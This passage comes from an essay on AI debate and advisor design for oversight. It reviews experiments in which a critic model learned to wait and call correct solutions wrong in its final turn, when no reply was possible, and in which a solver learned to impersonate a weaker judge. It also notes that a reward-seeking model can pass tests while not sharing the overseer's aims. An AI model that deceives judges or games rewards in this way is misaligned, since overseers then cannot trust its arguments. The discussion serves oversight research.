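*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes similar behaviour in a smaller experiment with easier mathematics problems. In one version, the critic learned to say at first that the solution looked correct, then call it wrong in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The solver's accuracy still rose, apparently because a correct solution was still its best chance of a reward. These results come from a single run of each version, and the researchers spent more effort refining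 the instructions for debate than those for consultancy.

*Debate with self play best of n optimization* also finds that selecting the solutions a judge likes best lowers accuracy and that adding a critic removes this effect, though it used only ten coding problems.

Developers may therefore get better solutions from a debate whose arguments they can't trust. Better solutions are enough if they plan to use only the solver afterwards, but the untrustworthy arguments are a serious problem for an overseer who wants to read the debate and decide for herself.

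### Advisors with the same mistakes

Opposed human advisors are most useful when one can see what the other has missed. If each of two AI models misses a kind of error 10% of the time, independently of the other, both will miss it only 1% of the time. If they miss it in the same cases, both will miss it 10% of the time, even if one is told to argue against the other.

The models in the debate experiments are probably even more alike than the products of competing companies. Carro and colleagues used the same model for both debaters, and Kenton and colleagues trained one model to play both roles. Elasky and colleagues always took the judge from the same model family as the critic. They accept that such a pair may fail in the same way, and planned to test pairs from different families.

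The nearest direct evidence comes from panels of AI judges. Carro and colleagues had groups of seven judges discuss a debate before giving their final answers. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong answer 8.6% of the time. When the panel included several different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong answer 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3% but did not improve the accuracy of the single-model panels.

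This favours variety, although the mixed panels differed in other ways too. They included some stronger models, and Carro and colleagues gave their panel members different personal backgrounds. The result also concerns judges, not advisors. Still, Collina and colleagues' theorem about competing AI advisors requires that the advisors' biases roughly cancel out, and an overseer who uses two copies of one model has little reason to expect that.

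### Building an ally instead

An AI developer can shape the advisor, whereas the mayor has to choose among the engineers who apply. If the developer could train a system that shared the overseer's preferences exactly, the overseer should use it under the ally principle. The ally's main weakness in Che and Kartik's model was that he didn't work hard enough, and extra computing time could make up for that.

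A developer has to judge an AI system's answers in order to train it, which is difficult when the judge is weaker than the system. Kenton and colleagues tried to train a solver alone to share the judge's aims, but the judge was weaker than the solver, and the solver learned to impersonate it. In debate, an opposing critic helps the judge during training, and the developer can later use the solver without the critic. She may therefore need the critic to train an advisor that shares her aims, even if she would rather take advice from that advisor alone.

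It is harder to tell whether the trained solver shares the overseer's aims. Kenton and colleagues also started some solvers with instructions to give wrong answers, and training overrode those instructions both with and without a critic. They suggest that solving the problem was the easier way to win, and they did not test aims that a model had acquired in earlier training. The test also used mathematics problems, which have definite answers, unlike many of the questions on which overseers most need advice. A system that gives correct answers because they earn the most reward looks the same in such a test as one that shares the overseer's aims, but the two may behave differently when a false answer would earn more.
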